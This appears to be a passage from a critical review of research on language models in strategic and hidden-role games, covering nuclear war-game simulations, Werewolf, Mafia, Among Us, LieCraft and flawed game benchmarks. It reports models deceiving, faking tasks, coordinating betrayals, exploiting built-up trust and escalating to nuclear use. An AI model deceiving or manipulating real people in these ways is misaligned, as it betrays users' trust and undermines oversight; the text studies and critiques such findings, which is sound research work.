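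GPT-5.2's actions matched its signals 75.3 percent of the time, Claude's 71.7 percent and Gemini's 50.0 percent. Claude's rate was 84 percent at low levels of escalation, but most of its higher-level actions went further than it had signaled. Payne concludes that Claude deliberately built trust when little was at stake and exploited it later.

The scoring exaggerates this contrast. An action counts as a match if it is within 50 points of the signal. Most conventional options are 10 points apart, while most nuclear options are 75 to 150 apart. A model that signals military exercises (40) and then launches a full-scale assault (80) therefore counts as consistent, while one that signals a nuclear test (250) and then directly threatens its opponent's forces (350) counts as inconsistent.

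Some mismatches between signal and action were also accidents. At nuclear levels, the program had a 5 to 15 percent chance of raising an action by one to three steps. In one game, after 18 turns in which it mostly showed restraint, GPT-5.2 signaled 725 and chose 725, but the program raised the action to 1,000. Payne lists the signal as 725 and the action as 1,000, and presents this as a surprise attack that exploited GPT-5.2's reputation.

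According to Payne's description of the decision process, players saw each other's signals only on the following turn, when they could also see the actions. A false signal could affect a player's reputation, so it still mattered, but it couldn't mislead an opponent about the move it accompanied. The messages in Tirapongprasert and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma had the same limitation.

The reasoning traces are better evidence of an intention to deceive. In *Shall we play a game?*, Payne (2026) quotes Claude's reasoning that its opponent probably expected restraint and that "this dramatic escalation exploits that miscalculation". Payne describes such reasoning as unprompted, but the models had to assess their opponent's credibility and how well their opponent could predict their moves. Gemini called its "intuitive with bravado" style a tool for unpredictability, but its instructions had already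 described the leader it was playing in almost those words. Payne responds that each model kept its own style whichever side it played.

At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games. All-out nuclear war occurred three times, once by Gemini's choice and twice because accidents escalated GPT-5.2's moves. No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions. Opponents de-escalated after only 25 percent of nuclear-level actions, so Payne concludes that nuclear threats rarely deterred them. Testing that conclusion requires comparing this rate with the rate after conventional moves.

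GPT-5.2 lost all four of its open-ended games against the other models but won six of its eight games with a deadline. On the last turn of one deadline game, it noted that it was behind and that "there is no future turn to recover", then used a tactical nuclear weapon and won. This reasoning suggests that it was reacting late to a losing position rather than carrying out a long-planned betrayal.

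### Whether the games invite aggression

One objection to all this evidence is that the stakes are fictional and the rules reward aggression. In Payne's simulation, the side that escalated further gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. Conceding therefore usually lost territory, which may be enough to explain why no model did it. In one scenario, the models were told that success required "decisive nuclear action" before the opponent could strike. The games with deadlines also used more alarming scenarios than the open-ended ones, so, as Payne acknowledges, the deadline alone may not explain GPT-5.2's change in behavior.

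In *Democratizing Diplomacy*, Duffy and colleagues' standard prompt tells models to "expand aggressively". When the researchers made the prompts even more aggressive, the share of Mistral Small's orders that kept a unit in place fell from 58.9 to 24.1 percent. How aggressively a model plays therefore depends partly on how the experimenter words the prompt.

Scoring can have the same effect. In the two-player war game in *Age of LLM* (2026), models accepted only one of 14 peace offers and three of 46 ceasefires. A win scored 3 points, and an agreed peace gave each side 1. If a loss scores nothing, a player should refuse peace whenever its chance of winning is above one in three. Two evenly matched players would each expect 1.5 points from fighting on, so both should refuse. The one accepted peace involved a model that was behind.

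Models also respond to the fictional setting. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) reports that several models refuse to answer when asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike, but all nine models tested took part when the same decision was presented as a move in an academic game. This supports the objection, because a choice made in a game may not reflect what a model would do if it believed the weapons were real. It also makes a model's refusal of a direct question weak evidence of what it would do if the decision were presented differently. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) cites earlier work in which rewording a crisis prompt, or running it again unchanged, altered models' decisions. Payne's 21 games are therefore too few to establish a stable tendency in any model.

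The objection is weaker at explaining why the models differed, since they faced the same rules. In Payne's alliance scenario, two copies of GPT-5.2 played for 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signaling. In the same scenario, a game between Claude and Gemini reached threats against cities and ended after 16 turns. These are single games, but they show that the rules didn't force every model to escalate. A better test would change only the reward for peace. If a model kept attacking when a settlement scored as much as a victory, the scoring could no longer explain its aggression.

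## Deception in hidden-role games

In Diplomacy, players can betray one another but can also win without doing so. In hidden-role games such as Werewolf, the players secretly on the hostile side have to mislead the others, who have to work out whom to distrust.

### One round of play

*Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) uses a classic eight-player version of Werewolf. Two players are werewolves, one is the Seer, one is the Doctor and four are ordinary villagers. At night, the werewolves choose someone to kill, the Doctor chooses someone to protect, and the Seer secretly checks one player. If the werewolves kill a villager on the first night, seven players remain in the morning, including both werewolves. They discuss what happened and vote, and the player with a majority against them leaves the game.

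The Seer may already have found a werewolf, but announcing it gives the werewolves a reason to kill the Seer the next night. A werewolf can also claim to be the Seer. Two wrong votes can lose the village the game. If it votes out an innocent player and the werewolves kill another overnight, five players remain. A second wrong vote leaves two werewolves and two others, and the werewolves win once they make up half the group.

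Mafia is the original name of Werewolf. Some versions have no Seer or Doctor, so players can rely only on talk, votes and deaths. In the video game Among Us, crewmates walk between rooms completing tasks, while impostors try to kill them unseen. When someone reports a body, the survivors meet, talk and vote. The crewmates win by voting out every impostor or by finishing their tasks.

### Willingness, skill and detection

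Researchers use hidden-role games to study a model's willingness to deceive when it could act honestly, its skill at misleading others, and its ability to tell deceptive players from honest ones. A werewolf's win rate depends on both its own skill at deception and the villagers' ability to detect it, since werewolves can win by lying well or because the villagers reason badly.

A model that plays a werewolf on instruction shows little about its willingness to deceive. The experimenter or the program assigns the role, the rules reward concealment, and every player knows that someone will lie.

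### What one suspicious claim is worth

Detection is difficult even for a player who reasons perfectly. Suppose that two of the seven remaining players are werewolves, and that one player claims to have a special role but refuses to name it. In past games, werewolves made this claim 60 percent of the time and everyone else 30 percent. For an observer with no other information, Bayes' rule gives the chance that the claimant is a werewolf:

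(2/7 × 0.6) / (2/7 × 0.6 + 5/7 × 0.3) = 4/9

The claim raises the chance that the claimant is guilty from 29 to 44 percent. Only the ratio between the two rates matters, so 20 and 10 percent would give the same answer. The claimant is still more likely to be innocent, because there are more innocent players to make the claim. But voting against the claimant is the observer's best choice, since the other six players have an average chance of only 26 percent.

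A second independent, equally strong sign would raise the chance to 8/13, or 62 percent. But werewolves who know which claims look suspicious can make them less often. If they make a claim exactly as often as villagers do, the claim no longer helps identify them.

### Scoring liars and listeners separately

In *WOLF*, Agarwal, Rana and colleagues (2025) tried to measure the production and detection of deception separately across 100 eight-player games of Werewolf. After each public statement, the speaker privately labeled it honest or deceptive, and the other players judged its honesty. The production score is the share of statements that speakers labeled deceptive. The detection score compares the other players' judgments with the speakers' labels.

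Players' labels of their own statements are a poor measure of lying. Villagers, who have no secret role to protect, called 71 percent of their statements deceptive, compared with 76 percent for werewolves. Agarwal and colleagues explain that villagers counted hedging and cautious omissions as deception. The paper's abstract gives the werewolf figure as 31 percent, with no explanation in the detailed results. The table behind the higher figures covers only 324 statements, about as many as ten games would produce.

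Agarwal and colleagues report that when listeners called a statement deceptive, they were right 71 to 73 percent of the time. But about 72 percent of the judgments concerned statements with a deceptive label, so listeners who flagged statements at random would have done about as well. By the published counts, listeners were right in 57 percent of all judgments, compared with the 72 percent they would have scored by calling every statement deceptive.

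Listeners may have done better at identifying roles. Average suspicion of werewolves rose from 52 to 62 percent over a game, while suspicion of villagers stayed near 45 percent. Even so, the werewolves won 70 of the 100 games, the villagers won 10, and 20 had no winner.

### Whether models hide better than people

*Hidden in Plain Text* (Kao, Vats and Davis, 2026) compared models with people. The study ran 35 games of Mafia, each with ten GPT-4o agents, two of them mafia members, and no special roles. GPT-4-Turbo read each transcript without the players' roles and named two suspects. It did the same for 28 games from an earlier study, in which the players were people recruited through an online work platform.

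The table shows how often this detector named at least one mafia member, with the number of transcripts in brackets.

| Transcript up to | Model games | Human games |
|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | 31% (35) | 46% (28) |
| Day 2 | 51% (35) | 57% (28) |
| Day 3 | 69% (32) | 74% (23) |
| Day 4 | 78% (9) | 63% (8) |
| All transcripts | 52% (111) | 59% (87) |
| Random guessing | 38% | 40% |

Kao and colleagues conclude that language models deceive better than people in this kind of game, but they have too little data to establish that. They count each game once for every day it lasted, so the 111 model transcripts come from only 35 games. Even if all the transcripts were independent, chance would produce an overall gap this large between models and people more than a third of the time. Much of the gap comes from day 1, when the detector did worse on the model games than random guessing would.

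The detector may also be unsuited to text written by models. The GPT-4o agents averaged 110 words a message, while the people averaged 6. The agents also sent more messages, so they wrote about 29,500 words a game, compared with about 430 for the people. The detector may have missed the mafia because they hid well, or because it couldn't find the clues in so much text. All ten agents also ran on the same model. If the innocent agents wrote the same kind of long, careful analysis as the mafia, the mafia would have blended in without any special skill at deception.

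Kao and colleagues doubt that length was the problem, because the detector did better with longer transcripts. But longer transcripts also include more night deaths, and the mafia kill only innocent players. By day 4, three night victims are no longer suspects. Someone who ruled them out and guessed randomly among the other seven players would name at least one mafia member 52 percent of the time, compared with 38 percent when guessing among all ten. The detector could therefore improve even if the extra text made its task harder.

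A fairer comparison would put people and models in the same games, limit everyone to messages of similar length, and use several detectors, including people. The human baseline should also include experienced players, since strangers who write six-word messages may not show how well people can deceive.

### Looking for signs in the language

Cui, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Tells of a Lying Machine*, looked for differences in wording instead. They analyzed 5,404 public statements from 150 twelve-player games of Chinese Werewolf played by 12 models. Their main comparison was between ordinary werewolves and ordinary villagers, because players with special roles talk about different things, such as the Seer's inspections. A simple text classifier separated the werewolf side from the good side with 86 percent accuracy, but it separated special good roles from ordinary villagers with 90 percent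 accuracy. High accuracy can therefore come from recognizing a role's usual topics rather than deception.

Werewolves used more words expressing certainty and more expressing uncertainty, after adjustment for model and statement length. Both differences were tiny, about one extra dictionary match per 1,400 words. Werewolves also seemed more emotional, but that result depended almost entirely on the word *tai* ("too"). One werewolf used it to call two matching reports "too much of a coincidence", which comments on the evidence and need not express emotion.

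Human raters found clearer differences in a sample of 392 statements. Without knowing the roles, they rated werewolves higher for over-explaining, presenting themselves as trustworthy, talking about themselves and using emotional emphasis. The largest difference, for over-explaining, was 0.42 points on a scale from 0 to 3.

Five models also classified speakers by side from a single statement, after seeing two examples from each side. They were right 61 to 70 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. In the seven-player example, suppose a judge is right 70 percent of the time about werewolves and villagers alike. If it flags a player as a werewolf, the chance that the player is one rises from 29 to 48 percent, so a vote based on the judge alone would still remove a villager slightly more often than a werewolf.

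Cui and colleagues didn't check whether any statement was true. Werewolves can state facts and villagers can make honest mistakes, so these signs of playing a werewolf may not be signs of lying. Werewolves also know who their teammates are, and that knowledge alone could change how they speak.

### Vague answers, false alibis and faked tasks

The kind of deception researchers find also depends on the set-up. Milkowski and Weninger (2026), in *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, ran 1,100 text-based games of Among Us with agents built on Llama 3.2 and used Gemini to label what the agents said in meetings. About 98 percent of statements were directives, such as a suggestion to check a particular room. Statements of fact, including denials and explanations, made up 1.7 percent of what impostors said and 0.5 percent of what crewmates said.

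Equivocation, meaning vague or noncommittal language, made up 91 percent of the deceptive statements, and outright falsehoods made up 2 percent. No type of deception reliably predicted who won. Milkowski and Weninger suggest that safety training discourages open lies but still permits misleading vagueness.

Problems with the labels make these findings less certain. Gemini classified the type of speech three times, and all three runs agreed on only 41 percent of statements. If each run had labeled 98 percent of statements as directives, they would have agreed on at least 94 percent, so at least one run must have labeled far fewer as directives. The labels for deception were more consistent, but vagueness is hard to interpret, because a statement that is evasive from an impostor, such as "I didn't really see what happened," may be honest from a crewmate.

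Milkowski and Weninger also found more equivocation in games with more ejections, which they interpret as a response to social pressure. But more ejections require more meetings, which give agents more chances to speak. The share of statements that were equivocal would be a better test than the total number.

Ahn, Kim and colleagues (2026) found almost the opposite mix in *Lies We Can See*. They built a three-dimensional version of Among Us in Minecraft and identified 23 kinds of deceptive act, 11 through movement or other physical actions and 12 mainly through speech. In 192 games with GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3.6-27B, about 92 percent of the verbal deceptions were falsifications, such as invented alibis and false accusations, and about 1 percent were equivocation. The two studies used different models and definitions, and half of Ahn and colleagues' impostor set-ups included worked examples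 of deceptive tactics. Still, the contrast is strong evidence against a general tendency for language models to deceive by being vague.

Movement lets an agent deceive without speaking, as a bet does in poker. An impostor can stand at a work station and pretend to complete a task, or walk past a body without reporting it. In the 192 games, the acts most strongly correlated with an impostor win were killing away from witnesses (0.43) and fleeing afterward (0.41). Among verbal acts, turning a target's own words against them had the highest correlation, at 0.21.

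This doesn't show that movement fools people better than speech. Impostors win by killing crewmates, so more kills would produce more of these labels and more victories even if nobody was deceived. Pretending to work is a clearer case of deception, but the evidence on it is mixed. In a comparison of models, the three most successful impostors faked 12.6 tasks a game, while the three least successful faked 1.9. In the 192 earlier games, the number of faked tasks had almost no correlation with winning (−0.07).

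Of the 12 models in that comparison, the ones that won more often as impostors also tended to win more often as crewmates, with a correlation of 0.71. A model's win rate as an impostor therefore seems to reflect general skill at the game as well as skill at deception. The agents depended on a text description of the whole map, including players' last known positions. When impostors had only a first-person view, they killed nobody in ten games.

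### The latest tournament results

Game Arena's Werewolf results come from about 31,500 games. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues estimated a separate rating for each model as Werewolf, Seer, Doctor and Villager, because a plain win rate would favor models that happened to draw the easier roles. Gemini 3 Pro Preview and Gemini 3 Flash Preview led on both the Werewolf and village sides. They also held the top two places when Kelly announced the Werewolf leaderboard in February 2026. The technical report came out in September but covers only models available in February. The prompts told agents to put their team's victory above their own survival, so the ratings measure how well models play, not how willing they are to deceive.

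Newer models have been tested in a related game, Blood on the Clocktower, in which every player has a special role and the good team tries to execute the leader of the evil team, the Demon. In *The benchmark where AIs have to lie to win*, Patel (2026) ran 386 games with one model playing the whole good team and another the whole evil team. GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, ranked first. Its rating was about 430 points above that of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, which implies that it would win about 92 percent of games between the two.

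In one game, Astra played the evil team against Claude Opus 5.5. The Demon claimed to be the Investigator, a good role that receives information about who might be evil. An evil teammate, whose power didn't depend on staying alive, privately suggested that the Demon accuse it. The good players executed the teammate, and one of them later used a power to confirm that the teammate had been evil. They then trusted the Demon, who survived and won.

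The good players' inference was reasonable, since good players are usually more likely than evil ones to accuse correctly. The evil team gave up a player to create misleading evidence. Its private messages show that it planned this in advance, which makes the case much better evidence of coordinated deception than a win alone. But Patel selected the example, so it doesn't show how often models carry out such plans.

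### Letting players choose whether to deceive

A game can measure willingness to deceive only if it offers an honest alternative. In *LieCraft* (Olson, Ratzlaff and colleagues, 2026), five players secretly choose their own roles at the start of each of three missions. Cooperators try to complete the mission and identify any defectors, who try to sabotage it without being caught. Each player in turn secretly plays a card. The group sees the shuffled cards, then talks and votes on whether to continue. At the end of a mission, the cooperators can accuse someone.

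Cooperators earn points for playing helpful cards and making correct accusations. Defectors earn points for playing harmful cards and a bonus for sabotage, which they lose if the cooperators catch a defector. A bad draw can force a cooperator to play a harmful card, so a defector who plays one can plausibly deny responsibility.

Olson and colleagues tested 12 models in ten stories with the same underlying rules. The table shows how often five of the models chose to cooperate.

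| Chose to cooperate (percent) | All stories | Fantasy quest | Insurance | Policing | Finance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95 | 76 | 100 | 100 | 99 |
| GPT-4o | 88 | 71 | 99 | 86 | 90 |
| Qwen2.5 | 78 | 12 | 95 | 87 | 83 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 53 | 85 | 100 | 12 | 15 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 20 | 13 | 23 | 22 | 13 |

These choices are better evidence of willingness to deceive than behavior in an assigned role, but the scoring makes them harder to interpret. To compensate defectors for the risk of exposure, Olson and colleagues looked for rewards that would give them an expected advantage of 3 to 10 points over cooperators. A model that maximized its expected score would therefore defect. Gemini's choices are consistent with that goal, while Claude's could reflect reluctance to deceive, caution about risk or a miscalculation.

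The points can't explain why the same model chose differently in different stories. Gemma cooperated every time in the insurance story, where defectors deny claims for profit, but only 12 percent of the time in the policing story, where defectors abuse their authority. A single average does little to predict what such a model would do in a new setting. Defection also isn't always the less ethical choice. In a story about a criminal gang, the cooperators carry out the crime and the defectors appear to be helping the police.

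Letting models choose whether to defect also makes their skill harder to compare. Claude was the most successful defector, but if it played each story equally often, about nine in ten of its defections came from the fantasy and criminal stories. Its success there may not carry over to the stories in which it almost never defected. Assigning roles at random in a separate set of games would give a fairer measure of skill.

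Olson and colleagues' classification of successful deceptive speech offers little support for their conclusion that all the models were willing to lie outright. For 10 of the 12 models, the share of outright falsehoods rounds to zero, and most of the speech consists of influencing others or shifting blame. The models clearly took roles that required concealment, but that is different from making false statements.

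Olson and colleagues also tested versions of the open models that they had altered to refuse fewer requests. The altered Gemma and DeepSeek models chose to defect much more often, while the Qwen and Llama models changed less. Overall, the altered models were more willing to deceive but worse at achieving their goals.

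## Comparing results across the two kinds of game

Feng and colleagues conclude from a table of published results that language-model agents do better in communication-focused games than in choice-focused ones, and they attribute the difference to the models' language skills. However, the scores in the table measure very different things. If the conclusion is right, a company could expect more from a model as a negotiator than as a bidder in an auction.

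### The survey's scores

Feng and colleagues divide each agent's score by the highest possible score and call the result the Relative Agent Score. In the Chinese card game Guandan, for example, GPT-4 scored 2.17 out of 4, or 54.25 percent. An agent passes if it scores above 60 percent, which they take as a sign of basic ability at the game.

| Game | Model | Measure | Agent (%) | People (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
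| **Choice-focused** | | | | |
| Prisoner's dilemma | GPT-3.5 | Share of defections | 34.6 | – |
| Texas Hold'em | GPT-4 | Correct actions | 65.5 | – |
| Guandan | GPT-4 | Points | 54.3 | – |
| StarCraft II | GPT-4 | Games won | 60.0 | – |
| Guess two thirds of the average | GPT-4 | Points | 91.6 | – |
| El Farol bar | GPT-4 | Points | 23.0 | – |
| Divide the dollar | GPT-4 | Points | 98.1 | – |
| Public goods | GPT-4 | Points | 89.2 | – |
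| Diner's dilemma | GPT-4 | Points | 0.9 | – |
| Sealed-bid auction | GPT-4 | Points | 24.2 | – |
| Battle royale | GPT-4 | Points | 86.8 | – |
| Pirate game | GPT-4 | Points | 85.4 | – |
| **Communication-focused** | | | | |
| Bargaining | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Efficiency | 88 | 89 |
| Bargaining | Qwen2 7B | Fairness | 87 | 71 |
| Negotiation | Llama 3 8B | Efficiency | 75 | 65 |
| Negotiation | Llama 3.1 8B | Fairness | 91 | 39 |
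| Persuasion | Qwen2 7B | Efficiency | 78 | 55 |
| Persuasion | Qwen2 7B | Fairness | 63 | 41 |
| Werewolf | GPT-4 | Games won | 52 | 52 |
| Jubensha, a detective role-playing game | GPT-4 | Murderers identified | 66 | – |

In divide the dollar, players name the share they want and get nothing if the total exceeds a dollar. In battle royale they take turns shooting at one another, and in the pirate game they propose and vote on ways to split gold.

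This comparison follows the survey's text in counting bargaining as a game of communication. With that grouping, the 12 choice scores average 59.5 percent and the eight communication scores average 75 percent. Seven of the 12 choice scores pass if StarCraft's score of exactly 60 counts as a pass, compared with seven of the eight communication scores.

The communication group's lead comes entirely from the six scores for efficiency and fairness. Without them, the group contains only Werewolf and Jubensha, which average 59 percent, almost the same as the choice group's average. Two games are too few to show that agents are equally good at both kinds, but they do not support the claim that agents are better at communication.

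A good reason to set those six scores aside is that efficiency and fairness describe the result for both players together, while most of the choice scores describe how well an agent pursues its own interest. A seller with a cost of 40 who immediately accepts 41 from a buyer who would have paid 100 has made a fully efficient deal but bargained terribly. A seller who holds out for 95 has bargained much better, but the result is less fair than an even split would be. People would fail three of the six tests, including fairness in negotiation, where they scored 39 percent. They may have bargained harder than the models.

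### Different models, and cooperation scored as failure

Eight of the 12 choice scores come from *How Far Are We on the Decision-Making of LLMs?* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark that tested 13 models in groups of identical agents. The survey uses only GPT-4 Turbo's scores, and other models scored very differently. GPT-4 Turbo scored 23.0 in the El Farol game and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B scored 75.7. In the diner's dilemma, GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.9 and Mixtral 8x22B scored 79.9.

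The six scores for efficiency and fairness, on the other hand, come from four different models. Even the two bargaining scores come from different models, so the table doesn't show that any single agent was both that efficient and that fair. If the choice group's average also used the best model for each of the eight games, it would rise from 59.5 to 73.4 percent.

Social dilemmas pose a further problem because their scoring penalizes cooperation. GPT-3.5 fails the prisoner's dilemma because it cooperated about 65 percent of the time. Huang and colleagues note that spontaneous cooperation also lowers a model's score in what they call betraying games, which include the public goods game and the diner's dilemma. GPT-4 Turbo's 0.9 in the diner's dilemma therefore almost certainly means that its agents nearly always ordered the cheap dish, the cooperative choice. Feng and colleagues attribute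 the low scores in these dilemmas to weak rational decision-making, but a disposition to cooperate could equally explain them, since an agent that prefers even outcomes fails the prisoner's dilemma and passes the fairness tests.

| How the scores are counted | Choice average (%) | Communication average (%) |
|---|---|---|
| As published | 59.5 | 75.0 |
| Bargaining moved to the choice group | 63.5 | 70.8 |
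| No efficiency or fairness scores | 59.5 | 59.0 |
| Best model in each of Huang and colleagues' eight games | 73.4 | 75.0 |
| Scores reversed in the three social dilemmas | 63.7 | 75.0 |

The last row changes less than one might expect, because reversing the scores turns the diner's dilemma from GPT-4 Turbo's worst game into its best but also turns its public goods score of 89.2 into 10.8. The model apparently cooperated in one dilemma and kept nearly everything for itself in the other.

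A pass mark also makes little sense for a win rate, because a win rate depends on the opponent. Two equally good players each win about half their games against each other, so both would fail a pass mark set well above 50 percent. In Werewolf, agents and people both won 52 percent of their games.

Only seven of the 20 scores are listed with a human result for comparison, and none of those seven is for a choice game. The newest models in the table date from 2024, so even a sound comparison of these scores would be weak evidence about current models. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that the variety of games and measures makes such comparisons difficult.

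### Winning because others fail

A tournament avoids some of these faults because the agents play one another under the same rules. *MINDGAMES* (2026) reports on a competition held for the 2025 NeurIPS conference, in which 76 teams entered 944 agents. The agents played 29,571 games of four kinds.

In Colonel Blotto, two players secretly divide 20 troops among three battlefields, and whoever sends more troops to a battlefield wins it. The prisoner's dilemma here has three players, who chat before each decision. In Codenames, one member of a team gives one-word clues to help a partner find secret words on a board. Secret Mafia is a six-player game similar to Werewolf.

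The organizers counted how many games in the final stage contained at least one invalid move.

| Game | Communication | Games with an error | What happens after an invalid move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colonel Blotto | None | 8.5% | One retry, then a loss |
| Prisoner's dilemma | Free chat | 0% | The program plays "cooperate" |
| Codenames | One-word clues | 38.6% | An illegal clue ends the game |
| Secret Mafia | Free discussion | 50.3% | One retry for a vote, then a forfeit; silent correction for some night actions |

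In Secret Mafia, an agent could rank high by making valid moves while others failed to. The top-ranked agent in the small-model division made an error in only four of its 130 games, but at least one other player made an error in 129 of them. In 61 games, an opponent's error led to a forfeit. Games that ended early through errors lasted fewer than three turns on average, instead of the usual eight to 12, so players often had little time to deceive or detect deception. The organizers conclude that the rankings are much easier to interpret in Colonel Blotto and the prisoner's dilemma.

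The evidence is stronger for Colonel Blotto than for the prisoner's dilemma, where the program replaced every invalid move with cooperation and recorded no error. An agent that wrote nonsense would have appeared to cooperate every time. The organizers suggest distrusting a ranking when more than about 30 percent of games contain errors and the typical failed game ends before half its expected length. This is a sensible warning sign, but it misses errors that a program corrects without recording them.

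These results don't show that talk makes a game harder to score, since the prisoner's dilemma also had free chat. In Secret Mafia, the discussion accepted any text, so the errors arose in the votes and night actions, where an agent had to name a valid target in the right format. Of the 444 games with errors, 45 involved an attempt to protect a player who was already out of the game.

The competition also shows how much an agent's results depend on the software around the model. One team built a Secret Mafia agent on GPT-5 nano and reported that it won 52 percent of games with a simple prompt. The rate rose to 62 percent when the team's program organized the game record for the model, and to 78 percent after the team added explicit estimates of each player's role and advice drawn from earlier games. A comparison between two games can therefore mislead even if both use the same model, because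 one agent may have had more support from its software.

### Empty answers recorded as moves

When a program replaces missing answers, it can also make a model appear to have a personality it doesn't have. Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026) found this in their own work, in *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*. They had seven models play 1,855 games of five kinds, published the results, then checked them against the raw transcripts and issued a correction.

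The main fault was a limit of 1,024 tokens per answer. Models that reason at length before answering often used up the limit and returned nothing. The program then filled in a fixed move without marking it as a substitute. In the prisoner's dilemma the fixed move was defection, and these substitutes made up 1,498 of Kimi K2's 1,920 moves. The first version of the study had credited Kimi K2 with "strategic defection timing". In the *MINDGAMES* competition, the same empty answer would have counted as cooperation.

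In an auction, the program replaced each missing bid with the equilibrium bid, half the item's value. About 89 percent of Kimi K2's bids were substitutes, which made its bidding look almost perfect.

The errors also distorted the ratings of models that had answered properly. Their ratings rose by 43 to 176 points in a bluffing game because they beat opponents that were not really playing, and fell by 116 to 144 points in the prisoner's dilemma because they lost to opponents that defected automatically.

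The second fault in the bluffing game was the standard that Pechon-Elkins and Chun used to judge the models. Each player secretly receives a number from 1 to 6 and claims a number at least that high. The higher claim earns 3 points. A player can challenge a claim, gaining 4 points if it was a bluff and losing 2 if it was true. In the equilibrium they now report, a player with a 1 claims 5 or 6 with equal probability, a player with a 2 claims 3 or 4, and everyone else tells the truth.

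A claim of 6 then comes from a real 6 with probability 1/6 and from a bluffing 1 with probability 1/12, so one such claim in three is a bluff. The expected gain from challenging it is

4 × 1/3 − 2 × 2/3 = 0

and the challenger has no reason to prefer either course. Players with a 1 or a 2 always bluff and players with a 3 never do, so the equilibrium rate of bluffing among players with low numbers (1 to 3) is 2/3. Over all six numbers it is 1/3.

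The first version used a target bluff rate of 0.340 for players with low numbers, calculated from payoffs that the program did not use. It reported that the models converged on this target, because the recorded rate drifted to 0.344 by the last rounds. Much of that drift came from empty answers by Kimi K2 and GPT-5-mini, which the program recorded as claims of 1, and a claim of 1 is never a bluff. Among real answers, the rate moved between 0.48 and 0.64 without settling at either target.

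A third fault reversed a finding about framing, which is the story and wording used to present a game while its payoffs stay the same. The researchers replaced their usual prompt with a formal or a minimal one, but the program that calculated the bluffing rates looked for the moves in a field that the new prompts left empty, and it reported the missing data as zero. The first version therefore reported that bluffing vanished under the new prompts.

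| Bluffing rate with a low number | Usual prompt | Formal prompt | Minimal prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.08 | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.58 |

GPT-4o-mini bluffed about eight times as often with the new prompts, while Claude Haiku's rate hardly changed. The cause is unclear, because the prompts differed in more than style. Only the usual prompt contained the word "bluff", and the new ones showed the range of legal claims more prominently.

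One of the withdrawn findings was a correlation of −0.95, reported in the first version, between skill at predicting a partner's confidence and skill at the bluffing game. Models that understood partners well seemed to be poor at competing with them. After Pechon-Elkins and Chun removed the invalid data, only four models had usable scores in both games. With so few, even a perfect correlation would not have been significant in the test they used.

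### Whether the model knows the game already

Many choice games are textbook examples, and a model may have read the answer during training. Nie, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models*, tested a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model that handles named textbook games perfectly. They gave it unnamed two-player games with random payoffs, in which one side's gain was the other's loss. Even counting only the best of four attempts, the model came close to an equilibrium in 34 percent of games when each player had two moves to choose from, 18 percent with three and 2 percent with five. Always choosing the move whose worst outcome was least bad would have met the same standard in 72, 74 and 28 percent.

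The drop reflects the type of answer required as well as memory. In a textbook game, a model can often succeed by naming one move, but these games required it to state the probability of every move for both players. Formatting problems can also look like weak reasoning. In the same test, a larger Qwen model scored close to zero, but only 8 percent of its answers were in the required format, so Nie and colleagues draw no conclusion about its ability.

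A better way to separate recall from calculation is to keep a familiar game and change its payoffs. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) did this with the ultimatum game. People often reject offers below about a third of the total, even though rejecting leaves them with nothing. In the altered version, a player who rejected an offer got 40 points out of 100, so anyone trying to maximize points should have rejected any offer below 40.

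Only one of 12 open-weight models, the one trained to reason, set the correct threshold for accepting offers. Qwen3-32B began rejecting offers up to 30 but accepted 33 and 37, which suggests that it was applying the usual human threshold from memory. Qwen3-8B accepted everything, including offers of 10 when rejecting them would have given it 40. It can't have been recalling how people play, so failing to follow new payoffs is not always a sign of memorization. These models are small, and Bin Tareaf switched off the Qwen3 models' optional reasoning mode.

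Evidence from board games is mixed. *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (2026) finds that models play much worse in unfamiliar positions. Their average loss per move, measured in hundredths of a pawn, was nearly eight times as large in the least familiar positions as in the most familiar. The decline remained after adjusting for how badly random legal moves do in the same positions.

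By contrast, *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory* (2026) finds that disguising tic-tac-toe and Nim mostly left performance unchanged. Models often recognized the games under the milder disguises, so they could still have used remembered strategies. They recognized the games much less often under the heavier disguises, but only some models played worse.

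Memorization could distort the survey's comparison in either direction. A model that remembers a game's equilibrium scores well when the scoring rewards equilibrium play, as in the benchmark's guessing game, where the lowest number scores best, but it may not do well against real opponents. Memorization could also affect results in games of communication, since guides to Werewolf and negotiation are easy to find online.

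### How much the wording matters

*The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026) includes two prompts for a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. In the first, the moves are "Cooperate" and "Defect". In the second, the player must either cooperate fairly or exploit the other person for personal gain. The second prompt also leaves out the name of the game, so if a model plays differently, the cause could be the moral language or a failure to recognize the dilemma.

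Showing the payoffs can change behavior too. *GT-HarmBench* (2026) presents models with realistic stories that have the structure of a known game. When the researchers added explicit payoffs to the stories, 14 models chose the equilibrium move 7.7 percentage points more often in the prisoner's dilemma and Chicken, and the move that was best for everyone 10.6 points less often. When given only the payoffs, without a story, the great majority of models defected. This matters for the survey's comparison because choice games are usually presented to models as a list of payoffs and communication games as a story.

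Bin Tareaf compared changes of this kind, which give a model different content, with changes that only present the same information differently. Changes to content, such as a moral framing or a selfish persona, significantly altered behavior in 56 of 111 comparisons, while changes to presentation did so in only 8 of 71. But some of the presentation effects were very large. Listing the two moves of a prisoner's dilemma in the opposite order lowered Qwen3-14B's cooperation by 58 percentage points and Llama 3.1 8B's by 40. Both drops are larger than the gap between the survey's two groups of games, which is less than 16 points.

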